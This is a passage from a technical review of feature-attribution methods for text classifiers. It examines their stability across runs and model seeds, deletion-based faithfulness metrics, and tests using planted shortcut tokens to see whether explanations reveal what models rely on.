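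The explanations also changed as words were deleted. For the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?", "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score of any remaining word after the first deletion and the lowest after the second. The second deletion removed the word that was least important at the time, and the network's answer did not change.

Leave-one-out scores involve no random sampling, so this jump can't be sampling noise. It happens because words interact. Deleting one word lowers another word's score by the size of their interaction, which was 0.90 for "not" and "bad" in the soup example. A word can therefore have little effect on the prediction but a large effect on another word's score, which Feng and colleagues call second-order sensitivity. They argue that a heatmap (a text with its words coloured by score) misleads readers by suggesting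 that the model adds up the effects of separate words.

### Overconfidence or a shortcut

Why would a network be 91% sure of its answer to "did"? Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the correct label of each training example. It never rewards the network for being unsure about nonsense, so confidence on nonsense can be high for no good reason. To test this idea, they trained the networks further on an objective with two parts:

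Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct answers to ordinary inputs x. The second rewards uncertainty on reduced inputs x̃, using the entropy H = −Σ p log p, which is highest when all answers are equally probable. λ sets the weight of the second sum.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed (from 77.41% to 78.03% on SQuAD), but the reduced inputs became longer. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with 52% confidence. Arrows in the table show values before and after the extra training. Human scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets.

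| Dataset | Mean words left | People, full input | People, reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 → 4.97 | 80.58% | 31.72% → 51.61% |
| VQA | 2.30 → 2.87 | 76.11% | 40.60% → 51.85% |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 → 2.20 | 76.40% | 27.66% → 32.37% |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.50 → 2.20 | 55.40% | 52.66% → 50.50% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.50 → 2.20 | 76.20% | 60.60% → 63.90% |

(The lengths for SNLI are averages over all three labels.) Training on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths did not have this effect, so the choice of deleted words mattered.

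Another possible explanation is that the remaining words are the shortcut the network used all along. The evidence for this is strongest on SNLI, where a classifier can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Feng and colleagues took 50 inputs per label that had been reduced using one network and gave them to a second network with a different design. The second network made the same prediction as the first 81.3% of the time, compared with the third it would have matched by always giving the same label. Both networks must therefore have learned something similar about these fragments, which a quirk in one network's confidence cannot explain.

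Some of what the models learned may be legitimate. If people's guesses about reduced hypotheses were unrelated to the correct label, their accuracies for the three labels would add up to about 100%. They add up to 141%, so the fragments still contain some information about the label, at least when read with the premise. Feng and colleagues' claim that reduced inputs do not support any label is therefore too strong for SNLI.

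For the Tesla question, "did" seems unlikely to be a shortcut, because the word occurs in questions with all kinds of answers and has no particular connection to Colorado Springs. The network may instead default to one span in this passage whenever the question is uninformative. That would still be a shortcut, but one based on the passage. Giving the network an empty question, or a different single word, would test this.

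To test whether "did" matters in ordinary questions, one could ask the network "How much did Astor invest?" about the same passage. If "did" triggers the answer about Colorado Springs, the network should give that answer here too. If it replies "$100,000", its strange behaviour is limited to fragments, as the overconfidence account predicts. The extra training does not show whether "did" matters in ordinary questions, because a network can learn to be unsure when "did" appears alone and still use it as a cue in complete questions. Input reduction is therefore a good way to find suspicious words, but it does not prove that the model relied on them in the original text.

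### Random error in the explainer

A change in an explanation is useful information about the model when it comes from a change in the model's behavior, but not when it comes from random error in the explainer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether explanations should be stable when the model is not, and answer that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model may want the scores to include its reactions to irrelevant details, while someone studying what the model predicts would prefer to ignore them. A search for spurious features is a kind of debugging, so the aim should be to remove the explainer's errors without hiding the model's.

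LIME draws a new random set of shortened copies each time, so it can give different scores for the same text and model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* ran it 100 times on single newsgroup messages and recorded the highest-scoring words each time. For one message about cryptography or electronics, LIME picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. When the task was to separate messages about Christianity from those about atheism, different runs could pick different words. The variation between runs therefore has to be measured for each text.

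*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on document images, provides a formula that also works for text. With R runs on the same input, it averages Spearman's ρ over all pairs of runs:

consistency = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ ρ(run a, run b)

Suppose ρ averages 0.85 over the 45 pairs among ten runs on a review, and 0.80 between runs on the original and runs on a reworded version. Most of the gap between 0.80 and 1 is then noise, because the average for the unchanged review is already 0.15 below 1. Without the 0.85 for comparison, the 0.80 would look like a sizeable effect of the rewording.

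Estimates of Shapley values have the same problem, especially for long texts. On Yelp reviews and MNLI pairs, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that the ranking of words was already much less stable at 20 tokens and became even less stable as texts grew longer. The rankings can differ even when the scores are numerically close, probably because long texts contain many words with scores near zero, which small errors can reorder.

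### Noise added to the model's output

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the model's contribution to the discrepancy from the explainer's. They used LIME and two ways of estimating Shapley values to explain three kinds of text classifier, including BERT, on four datasets. In one condition, they added random noise to the internal representations of the input words, which affected both the model and the explainer. In the other, they left the input unchanged and added noise to the model's output probabilities, which affected only the explainer. They adjusted the noise so that both conditions reduced accuracy by similar amounts.

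As the input noise increased, Kendall's τ and the overlap of the top five words both clearly fell. Output noise had almost no effect on either. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is probably the main source of unstable explanations.

The result for output noise may be less informative than it looks. LIME and the Shapley methods run the model on many shortened copies of a text, and it is unclear from the paper whether each copy got its own noise. If all copies shared the same noise, every score would change by the same factor and the ranking would not change for any explainer. Independent noise should have had a visible effect. At the strongest level, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, on probabilities between 0 and 1. With the 200 copies that Tang and colleagues used, this would add a random error of roughly 0.14 to each LIME score, more than most words in a long review contribute.

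They also simulated LIME's regression for 20-word texts and found that it magnifies errors in the probabilities only moderately. But neither experiment measures how much the scores vary when LIME draws new copies of the same text, the noise seen in the repeated runs. Adding noise to internal representations also differs from rewording because the result usually doesn't correspond to actual words.

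Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, propose another way to keep changes in the model's behavior out of the comparison. They compare explanations only for inputs that the model puts in the same class with nearly the same score. Their experiments use images. In one example, slight random noise made the network misclassify about half of the altered copies, so a changed explanation for those copies would not be surprising. The restriction would be easy to apply to text, but it would not exclude every change in what the model relies on. A classifier could give two versions of a review the same probability while relying on "excellent" in one and "wonderful" in the other.

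In some cases, mathematics shows that the model and the explainer both matter. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies a variant of LIME and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over many noisy copies of an input. For both,

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ ≤ (G / 2σ) × ‖x − x′‖

where G is the steepest gradient of the model and σ is the size of the noise in the copies. A model whose output changes abruptly has a high G, which allows its explanations to change quickly. The user of the explainer chooses σ, and doubling it halves the limit. But averaging over a wider area also makes the explanation less specific to the input. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, derive related guarantees for SHAP and other explainers.

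Li, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* that explanations can also be manipulated deliberately without changing the model's output.

### Models that differ only in their random start

Another test keeps the text the same and changes the model. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers identically except for the random starting values of the layers added on top of a pretrained language model. They used BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both, on four datasets. Each pair agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions.

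Zafar and colleagues then took the quarter of the words with the highest scores from each classifier and computed the Jaccard index, using only texts on which both made the same prediction. For comparison, they did the same with a trained classifier and one whose added layers still had random values. These are the averages over all models and datasets:

| Explainer | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
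|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The Jaccard index makes the disagreement look larger than it is. When both sets contain the same number of words, an index of 65% means that they share 79% of their words. Two random sets would have an index of about 14%. But agreement on individual texts can be much lower than average. Two classifiers called a review of "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" positive, but only "at" and "yarn" were in the top quarter of words for both, giving an index of 20%.

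The second column is more troubling because, for the three gradient methods, a trained classifier's explanations were nearly as similar to those of an untrained classifier as to those of its trained counterpart. Much of what these methods highlight therefore doesn't depend on what the added layers learned about the task. It may come from the underlying pretrained language model, which was not randomised. SHAP did much better on this test.

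When trained twins get different explanations, both explanations could be right. Zafar and colleagues suggest that one cause of the differences is redundancy. If a review contains several words of praise, one classifier may use some of them and its twin others. Zafar and colleagues base the test on a requirement by Sundararajan and colleagues that two networks should get identical attributions if their outputs are identical on every possible input. The twins don't meet that condition, because they disagree on some ordinary texts. They may disagree more often on the incomplete texts that SHAP uses, where random initial weights can have a larger effect.

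The choice of explainer still matters. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten BERT models that differed only in their initial weights, and its own method, ALTI, gave more similar explanations than gradient methods did. Scoring whole sentences instead of words also often makes explanations more similar, though *More Than Words* (2021) reports exceptions. For BERT on IMDB, SHAP selected the same top sentences for both twins in 53% of cases. Part of this advantage comes from having fewer units to choose from. In a four-sentence review, the top quarter is one sentence, so two random choices would match a quarter of the time.

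Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) show how the task affects the stability of explanations in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. They fine-tuned 200 copies of a RoBERTa or CamemBERT model per dataset, varying only the random seed. Their explainer used no random sampling, so it added no noise between runs. In one artificial task, every sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. The explanations were almost identical across models, with nearly all the weight on the name.

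Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that the absence of "John" defined the second class. For that class, the average correlation between each model's scores and the mean of the other models' scores fell to about 0.7, although the models still classified every text correctly. An attribution can only score words that are present, so it cannot show that "John" is missing. The same limitation affects any classifier that relies on the absence of a word.

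In this experiment, the models that depend on one name have the most stable explanations. A single, highly predictive word should produce equally stable explanations even if it is spurious, so stability does not indicate that a model uses the right evidence. On real data, explanations were more stable for classifiers separating astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for those separating French news reports from opinion pieces. The specialised vocabulary of the abstracts is a likely reason, but the two tasks also differ in language, model and text length.

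Loncour and colleagues suggest looking at the distribution of explanations across such models instead of a single one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes doing this in a principled way as still an open problem. Training 200 copies is also impractical for large language models, so researchers usually perturb the input of one model. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) added noise to the word representations of Phi-3 medium, a text-generating model, and also tested whether scores stay stable when a sentence changes between active and passive voice. The paper's own method was the most stable, but its developers ran the comparison, which makes the result weaker evidence.

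Choosing the most stable explainer can mean choosing a less accurate one. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough for the correct scores to be known. LIME was the least stable of the three, but its scores were the closest to the correct ones.

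## Testing whether explanations reveal what the model relies on

An explanation can stay the same after every rewording and still be wrong. Nobody knows the correct importance scores for a large neural network, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They may delete the words an explanation highlights, or check whether they can use it to predict the model's answers to edited questions. They may also plant a shortcut in the training data, so they know in advance what a correct explanation must highlight.

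### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. If a sentiment classifier relies on "Spielberg", an explanation that highlights "moving" and "superb" is plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights "Spielberg" is faithful but may look like a mistake. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

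Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's ratings cannot test faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with words that people marked as evidence doesn't test faithfulness either, because those words show what the model should have used. It also proves little if users make better decisions with the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the correct predictions more and so make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

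According to Jacovi and Goldberg, published tests of faithfulness depend on three assumptions:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. The comparison of trained twins by Zafar and colleagues depends on this.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them. Stability checks depend on this.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deletion tests depend on this.

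None of these is strictly true. In "The soup was not bad", for example, the contributions of "not" and "bad" are not independent. Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that every explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find an input on which the two disagree. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, instead of asking whether a method is faithful.

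### Deleting the highlighted words

The most widely used measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let r be the words that an explanation selects from a text x, and m the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

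High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model loses confidence without the selected words. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the selected words alone are almost enough for the original prediction.

In the soup example, the classifier gives the full sentence a 0.80 probability of being positive, "The soup was" 0.50 and "The soup was bad" 0.05. Suppose it also gives "not bad" alone 0.78 and "not" alone 0.40.

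| Selected words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 |
| not | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |

Most readers would call "not bad" the better explanation, and it has better sufficiency. But "not" alone has much higher comprehensiveness, because deleting it reverses the sentence's meaning, while deleting both words leaves a neutral fragment.

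For explanations that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues separately delete the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They average sufficiency over the same percentages. The table shows their results for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. Attention weights are numbers that control how much each word contributes when the network combines its word representations.

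| Explainer | Agreement with people's evidence | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Simple gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME did best on both deletion measures in six of the seven datasets, but attention weights matched human judgments better than LIME in five. DeYoung and colleagues see this as further evidence that attention may be plausible to people without being faithful to what the model relies on.

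However, LIME has a built-in advantage because it chooses its words by running the model on shortened texts, which is also how the test scores them. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this circularity explicit. Computing these measures takes only the input, the explanation and the model's outputs, so a program can search directly for the explanation with the best score. The paper also proves that leave-one-out scores are optimal on two related measures. One of them checks whether the words' scores are in the same order as the drops in probability from deleting each word, and those drops are the leave-one-out scores. Hase and colleagues also search for the words that optimise comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

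An explanation found this way is a good guide to which deletions affect the prediction. But its high score is not independent evidence of what the model uses in complete texts, especially since shortened texts are often out of distribution.

Altering the model can also raise the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to do this without changing any prediction or explanation. Suppose the model gives its prediction a probability of 0.80, and the altered model gives it 1 when shown only the selected words and 0 when shown only the remaining words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80 and sufficiency is −0.20, the best possible values for that prediction. The scores would be the same whichever words the explanation selected. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) urge researchers to stop competing for better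 results on such unreliable evaluations.

### Predicting answers to edited questions

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, replace deletion with realistic edits. In their main example, a RoBERTa model trained on HotpotQA correctly answers "yes" when asked whether two films are both documentaries. Two methods that score single words, integrated gradients and DiffMask (which learns which words it can hide without changing the answer), give high scores to "documentary" in the descriptions of both films. A reader would naturally conclude that the model compares the two descriptions.

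Ye and colleagues replaced "documentary" with "romance" in one description, then in the other, then in both. The answer should have changed each time, but the model always predicted "yes". An attribution that scores pairs of words had highlighted connections with words in the question and given little weight to "documentary". This attribution looked less sensible than the scores for individual words, but it matched the model's behaviour better.

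The word scores may be correct but measure a different change from the edit. Integrated gradients compare the text with a baseline in which the word is missing, whereas the edit replaces the word with another genre. If the model's output depends on whether a description names a genre, but not on which one, removing the word could change the output even though replacing it doesn't.

Their procedure has three steps:

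1. State a hypothesis about the model, for example that it compares the genres of the two films.
2. Make realistic edits to a set of original examples, and run the model on them to find out for which examples the hypothesis holds.
3. For each original example, predict the outcome of step 2 from the explanation alone.

The third step measures simulatability, which is how well one can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs from its explanation. For the yes/no questions, let z = 1 if at least one edit changes the answer, and z = 0 if none does. Let P be the set of words that the edits replace. With word scores sᵢ or pair scores sᵢⱼ, the importance of these words is

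f = Σ sᵢ over all words i in P

f = Σ sᵢⱼ over all pairs with at least one word in P

The prediction is z = 1 if f is above a threshold. Simulation accuracy is the share of original examples for which this prediction is correct.

Ye and colleagues ran three tests, all on RoBERTa models:

- **Yes/no questions.** They made three edits for each of 50 HotpotQA questions. For "Were Ulrich Walter and Léopold Eyharts both from Germany?", the edits change who is described as German or French.
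- **Bridge questions.** These 50 HotpotQA questions require a fact from one paragraph to find the answer in another. One asks which government position a certain woman held, and the model finds the right answer, an ambassadorship. When the context also mentions that Hillary Clinton served as secretary of state, the model gives that post instead, so it has ignored the part of the question that identifies the woman. The prediction here depends on how much of the question's total score falls on its main clause.
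- **Added sentences.** For 276 SQuAD questions with added sentences from Jia and Liang's collection, the task is to predict whether the model resists all of them. The prediction depends on the scores of the names and numbers in the question.

Two of the pairwise methods use attention weights, of which a network like RoBERTa has one for every pair of words in each of its layers. Attention attribution applies integrated gradients to all these weights at once. Ye and colleagues argue that this distorts the scores, because the weights in higher layers depend on those in lower ones. Their own version changes one layer at a time:

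score(Aᵢ) = Aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αAᵢ)/∂Aᵢ dα

where Aᵢ contains the attention weights of layer i and F is the model's output. The score of a word pair is the sum over all layers. Archipelago, the third pairwise method, scores a group of words by hiding all the others.

| Basis for the prediction | Yes/no | Bridge | Added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0% | 56.0% | 52.1% |
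| The model's confidence | 64.0% | 66.0% | 58.3% |
| **Scores for words** | | | |
| LIME | 72.0% | 74.0% | 67.7% |
| SHAP | 72.0% | 76.0% | 65.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% |
| DiffMask | 66.0% | 68.0% | 57.6% |
| **Scores for pairs** | | | |
| Archipelago | 56.0% | 62.0% | 58.6% |
| Attention attribution | 66.0% | 72.0% | 69.4% |
| Layer-by-layer version | 84.0% | 78.0% | 70.0% |

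On yes/no questions, the layer-by-layer version predicted 42 of 50 outcomes correctly, compared with 36 for the best word-level methods. On bridge questions, it beat SHAP by one question. Ye and colleagues conclude that pairwise scores suit reading comprehension better because the task is about how the question relates to the passage. The yes/no result supports this for their own method. But Archipelago, which also scores interactions between words, did worse than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on every test, so scoring pairs is not enough by itself.

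The accuracies also overestimate what a user could achieve, because each method's threshold is the one that works best on the same examples. For instance, the model's confidence has an AUC of 49.8% on yes/no questions, which is about chance, but the best threshold still gives it 64% accuracy. AUC (the chance that a method ranks a random example with z = 1 above one with z = 0) doesn't depend on a threshold. By this measure, the layer-by-layer version still does better on yes/no questions, scoring 87.9% compared with 75.2% for the best word-level method.

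None of these methods can explain how paragraph order affects a model's answers, because they score only words or word pairs. When Ye and colleagues reordered the paragraphs, the model often gave a different answer, perhaps because it had learned that the answer tends to be in the first paragraph.

### Planting a shortcut in text

It is hard to choose between conflicting explanations without knowing what the model relies on. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared explanations of a BERT model's prediction for a film-review sentence containing the name "eastwood". One gradient method gave the name the highest score of any word, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

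Bastings and colleagues therefore trained models that had to rely on particular tokens. They started with three datasets (SST-2 and IMDB film reviews, and Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels) and enlarged each by 20% with copies of its texts. They inserted tokens that occur nowhere in the original data and set the label accordingly. There are three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
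- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the first one determines the label.

To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they tested it on texts that all contained the tokens, with labels set by the shortcut. Accuracy was at least 99.7%. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. These results justify treating the planted tokens as the most important ones.

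An explainer should then rank these tokens highest. For a shortcut of k tokens, precision is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over all test texts. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. "Gradient length" scores each token by the length of its gradient vector, which shows how strongly the token matters but not which label it favours. The LSTM is an older recurrent network.

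| Model | Explainer | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LSTM | Gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |

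The best explainer for BERT is close to the worst for the LSTM. An explainer's success on single tokens is also a poor guide to its success on pairs. A precision of 0.5 on a pair typically means the explainer finds one of the two tokens, and the other may be far down the list. For the LSTM on toxic comments, a reader using gradient length would have to check 26 tokens on average to find both parts of the token-in-context shortcut.

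Small technical choices can also change the results a lot. The figures for integrated gradients on BERT use the mask token as the baseline. Using zeros instead lowers precision on the single-token shortcut in SST-2 from 0.71 to 0.29. Averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking its length lowers precision on BERT from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. These differences are large, but small differences between methods may be due to chance because each figure comes from one trained model.

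Gradient length succeeds on BERT, but Zafar and colleagues found that simple gradients give trained and untrained classifiers similar explanations. These results could both be right if a planted token reliably ranks first while the rest of the ranking still depends mostly on the pretrained model.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for, but a person examining a finished model usually doesn't and has to notice that something in an explanation is out of place. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using only image classifiers, which predicted bone age from hand X-rays, arthritis from knee X-rays, or the breed of a dog.

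They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To measure a model's reliance on a signal, they used

spurious score = P(model predicts the class after the signal is added | it predicted another class before)

This score is a flip rate that counts only flips to one class. If adding the tag to 100 X-rays of older children makes a model classify 90 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if it scores above 0.85 for a signal, and "normal" if it scores below 0.1 for all signals and classes.

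They then compared attributions, which for images are maps of the important pixels. For the spurious model, the correct map highlights only the tag. The table shows how similar each model's maps were to that map, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. Every image contained the tag, but the normal model does not rely on it, so its maps should have had low scores.

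| Explainer | Bone age, spurious / normal | Knee, spurious / normal | Dogs, spurious / normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag almost as much when the model ignores it as when the model relies on it. For dogs, the simple gradient even scores higher for the normal model. To find out whether the model relies on a highlighted tag, someone still has to remove the tag from the image or add it to others. For the blurred background, no attribution method reliably identified the signal, even when the testers knew about it.

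Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unsuspected tag by comparing the two models' maps for images without the tag. If the maps are alike, nothing in them will alert a user to the shortcut. The similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation but only 0.32 to 0.42 for the other three methods, a range that is mostly weak on their scale. They still conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. They may be right, because a user normally sees only one model's maps and could not tell that they were unusual. But the similarity scores alone don't establish this without a comparison between two normal models, which would have shown how much maps differ when there is no shortcut.

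Their user study tests the conclusion more directly. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups knew about the possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives median ratings.

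| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants who saw TCAV explanations rejected the spurious model. Explanations made uninformed participants more cautious, since their median rating for this model was 3 with any type of explanation and 4 without one. But a rating of 3 would probably not keep a defective model out of use, and influential training images also lowered the median for the normal model to 3.

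Adebayo and colleagues advise using attributions to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal, by explaining the class that the signal favours on inputs that contain it. Ye and colleagues' procedure also starts from a suspicion, and UNMASK can test only patterns that GPT-4o has already suggested.

The results may be less discouraging for text, since the crowdworkers in the newsgroup experiment noticed header words in LIME's explanations without being told which features to suspect. But some spurious features of text, such as the number of words that a premise and a hypothesis share, are properties of the whole input, like the blur. Bastings and colleagues also doubt that people could work out a rule about grammar or word position from a dozen highlighted texts.

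### Explanations that rationalise the output

An explainer can also attribute an answer to a word the model never learned to use, because the word appears whenever the model gives that answer. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this explanatory inversion. In their view, such an explanation works backwards from the output instead of showing how the input led to it.

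They added the misleading feature only to the test data, after training. For text, they trained TinyBERT, a very small relative of BERT, to detect whether a sentence contains "apple" or "banana". They then inserted "peach" into 95% of the positive test sentences. "Peach" therefore correlates with the positive label, but the model had no chance to learn this, so a good explanation should give the word no importance.

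Their inversion score combines two quantities:

inversion score = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

R is the correlation between changes in the attributions and changes in the model's output when features are perturbed. F is the average effect of masking a feature, weighted by its attribution. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1.

| Explainer | R, before → after "peach" | F, before → after | Inversion score, before → after |
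|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 7.4% → 46.0% | 14.2% → 11.0% | 60.9% → 70.8% |
| LIME | 3.2% → 5.4% | 18.0% → 17.5% | 58.0% → 58.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9% → 20.1% | 12.4% → 5.9% | 62.3% → 68.0% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that inversion occurs with every explainer and increases when a spurious feature is present. On this task, the increase is clear for SHAP and integrated gradients but negligible for LIME.

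However, the score is hard to interpret as a measure of working backwards. LIME's 58.0% comes almost entirely from its low F, and would still be 58.0% if R were zero. F depends on masking, so it has the same circularity as deletion tests. A high R isn't obviously bad either, because a faithful explanation should change when an edit changes the model's output. "Peach" is also a risky choice of irrelevant word. A language model represents the names of fruits similarly, so a classifier that has learned to respond to "apple" and "banana" may respond to "peach" too. An explanation that highlights "peach" would then be correct. Running the classifier on sentences with "peach" but neither of the other fruits would show whether it responds to "peach".

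Tan and colleagues also propose a correction that perturbs each feature slightly without changing the prediction, recomputes the attributions, and reduces the scores that fluctuate most. Across all their tests on tables, images and text, adding a spurious feature raised the inversion score by an average of 1.8 percentage points less with the correction than without it. For LIME on text, though, the correction increased the rise from 0.4 to 2.1 points.

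### Flagging unusual reliance on the image or the text

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) presents counterfactual modality attribution, a way to look for shortcuts without knowing in advance what they are. The method is for classifiers that receive both an image and a text. It measures how much each contributes to a prediction and flags inputs for which the balance is unusual.

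For each input, generative models propose small changes to the image and the text until the prediction changes. The method then runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited parts. Let v be the log-odds of the original prediction, log(p / (1 − p)). The contributions are

image = v(original image, edited text) − v(both edited)

text = v(edited image, original text) − v(both edited)

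interaction = v(both original) − v(original image, edited text) − v(edited image, original text) + v(both edited)

Suppose v is 3.2 for the original input, 2.5 with only the text edited, −1.0 with only the image edited and −1.5 with both edited. The image then contributes 4.0, the text 0.5 and the interaction 0.2. The image accounts for 85% of the total, so the classifier depended mainly on it here.

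This may be entirely proper, which is why the method compares the three contributions with those for a reference group of n training inputs. The rank of an input x is

α(x) = (1 + number of reference inputs at least as unusual as x) / (n + 1)

With n = 200 and a cut-off of 0.10, the method flags x if at most 19 reference inputs are as unusual as x. A person can then look at the edit that changed the prediction.

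Hasić and colleagues planted shortcuts in two datasets and trained classifiers based on the 4-billion-parameter language model Gemma 3. One dataset pairs handwritten digits with short text records. In one condition, a small mark in the corner of 2% of the images indicates a zero, and in another, a line beginning "Site:" reveals the digit. The other dataset, OpenI, pairs medical images with reports, and a hospital marker in 6% of the images indicates an abnormal result. The tests include only shortcut cases in which the classifier followed the shortcut even though the other evidence contradicted it.

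| Inputs | Flagged at 0.10 | Flagged at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, no shortcut | 0% | 4.4% |
| Digits, mark in image | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, "Site:" line in text | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| OpenI, no shortcut | 0% | 6.7% |
| OpenI, marker in image | 100% | 100% |

The new method separated shortcut cases from the others with an AUC of 0.987 for digits and 1.000 for OpenI. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates image, text and interaction, did practically as well (0.985 and 1.000). The new method's main advantage is that its edits show where the shortcut is. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap between the edited region and the planted image shortcut was 0.97 for digits and 0.84 for OpenI. The best of the other methods reached 0.56 and 0.15.

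These tests are very small, with at most 15 inputs in each digit group and 10 in each OpenI group. A method that wrongly flagged 15% of normal inputs would have about a one in eleven chance of flagging none out of 15. The reference groups also included four examples of each shortcut, which is realistic for rare shortcuts, but the method depends on shortcuts being rare. If half of the training images had the hospital marker, relying on it would look normal, as Hasić and colleagues acknowledge. The method also needs the shortcut to shift the balance between image and text. On OpenI, text already accounts for 72% of the attribution without a shortcut, so a spurious phrase in the report might change the balance very little. Hasić and colleagues did not plant a text shortcut there.

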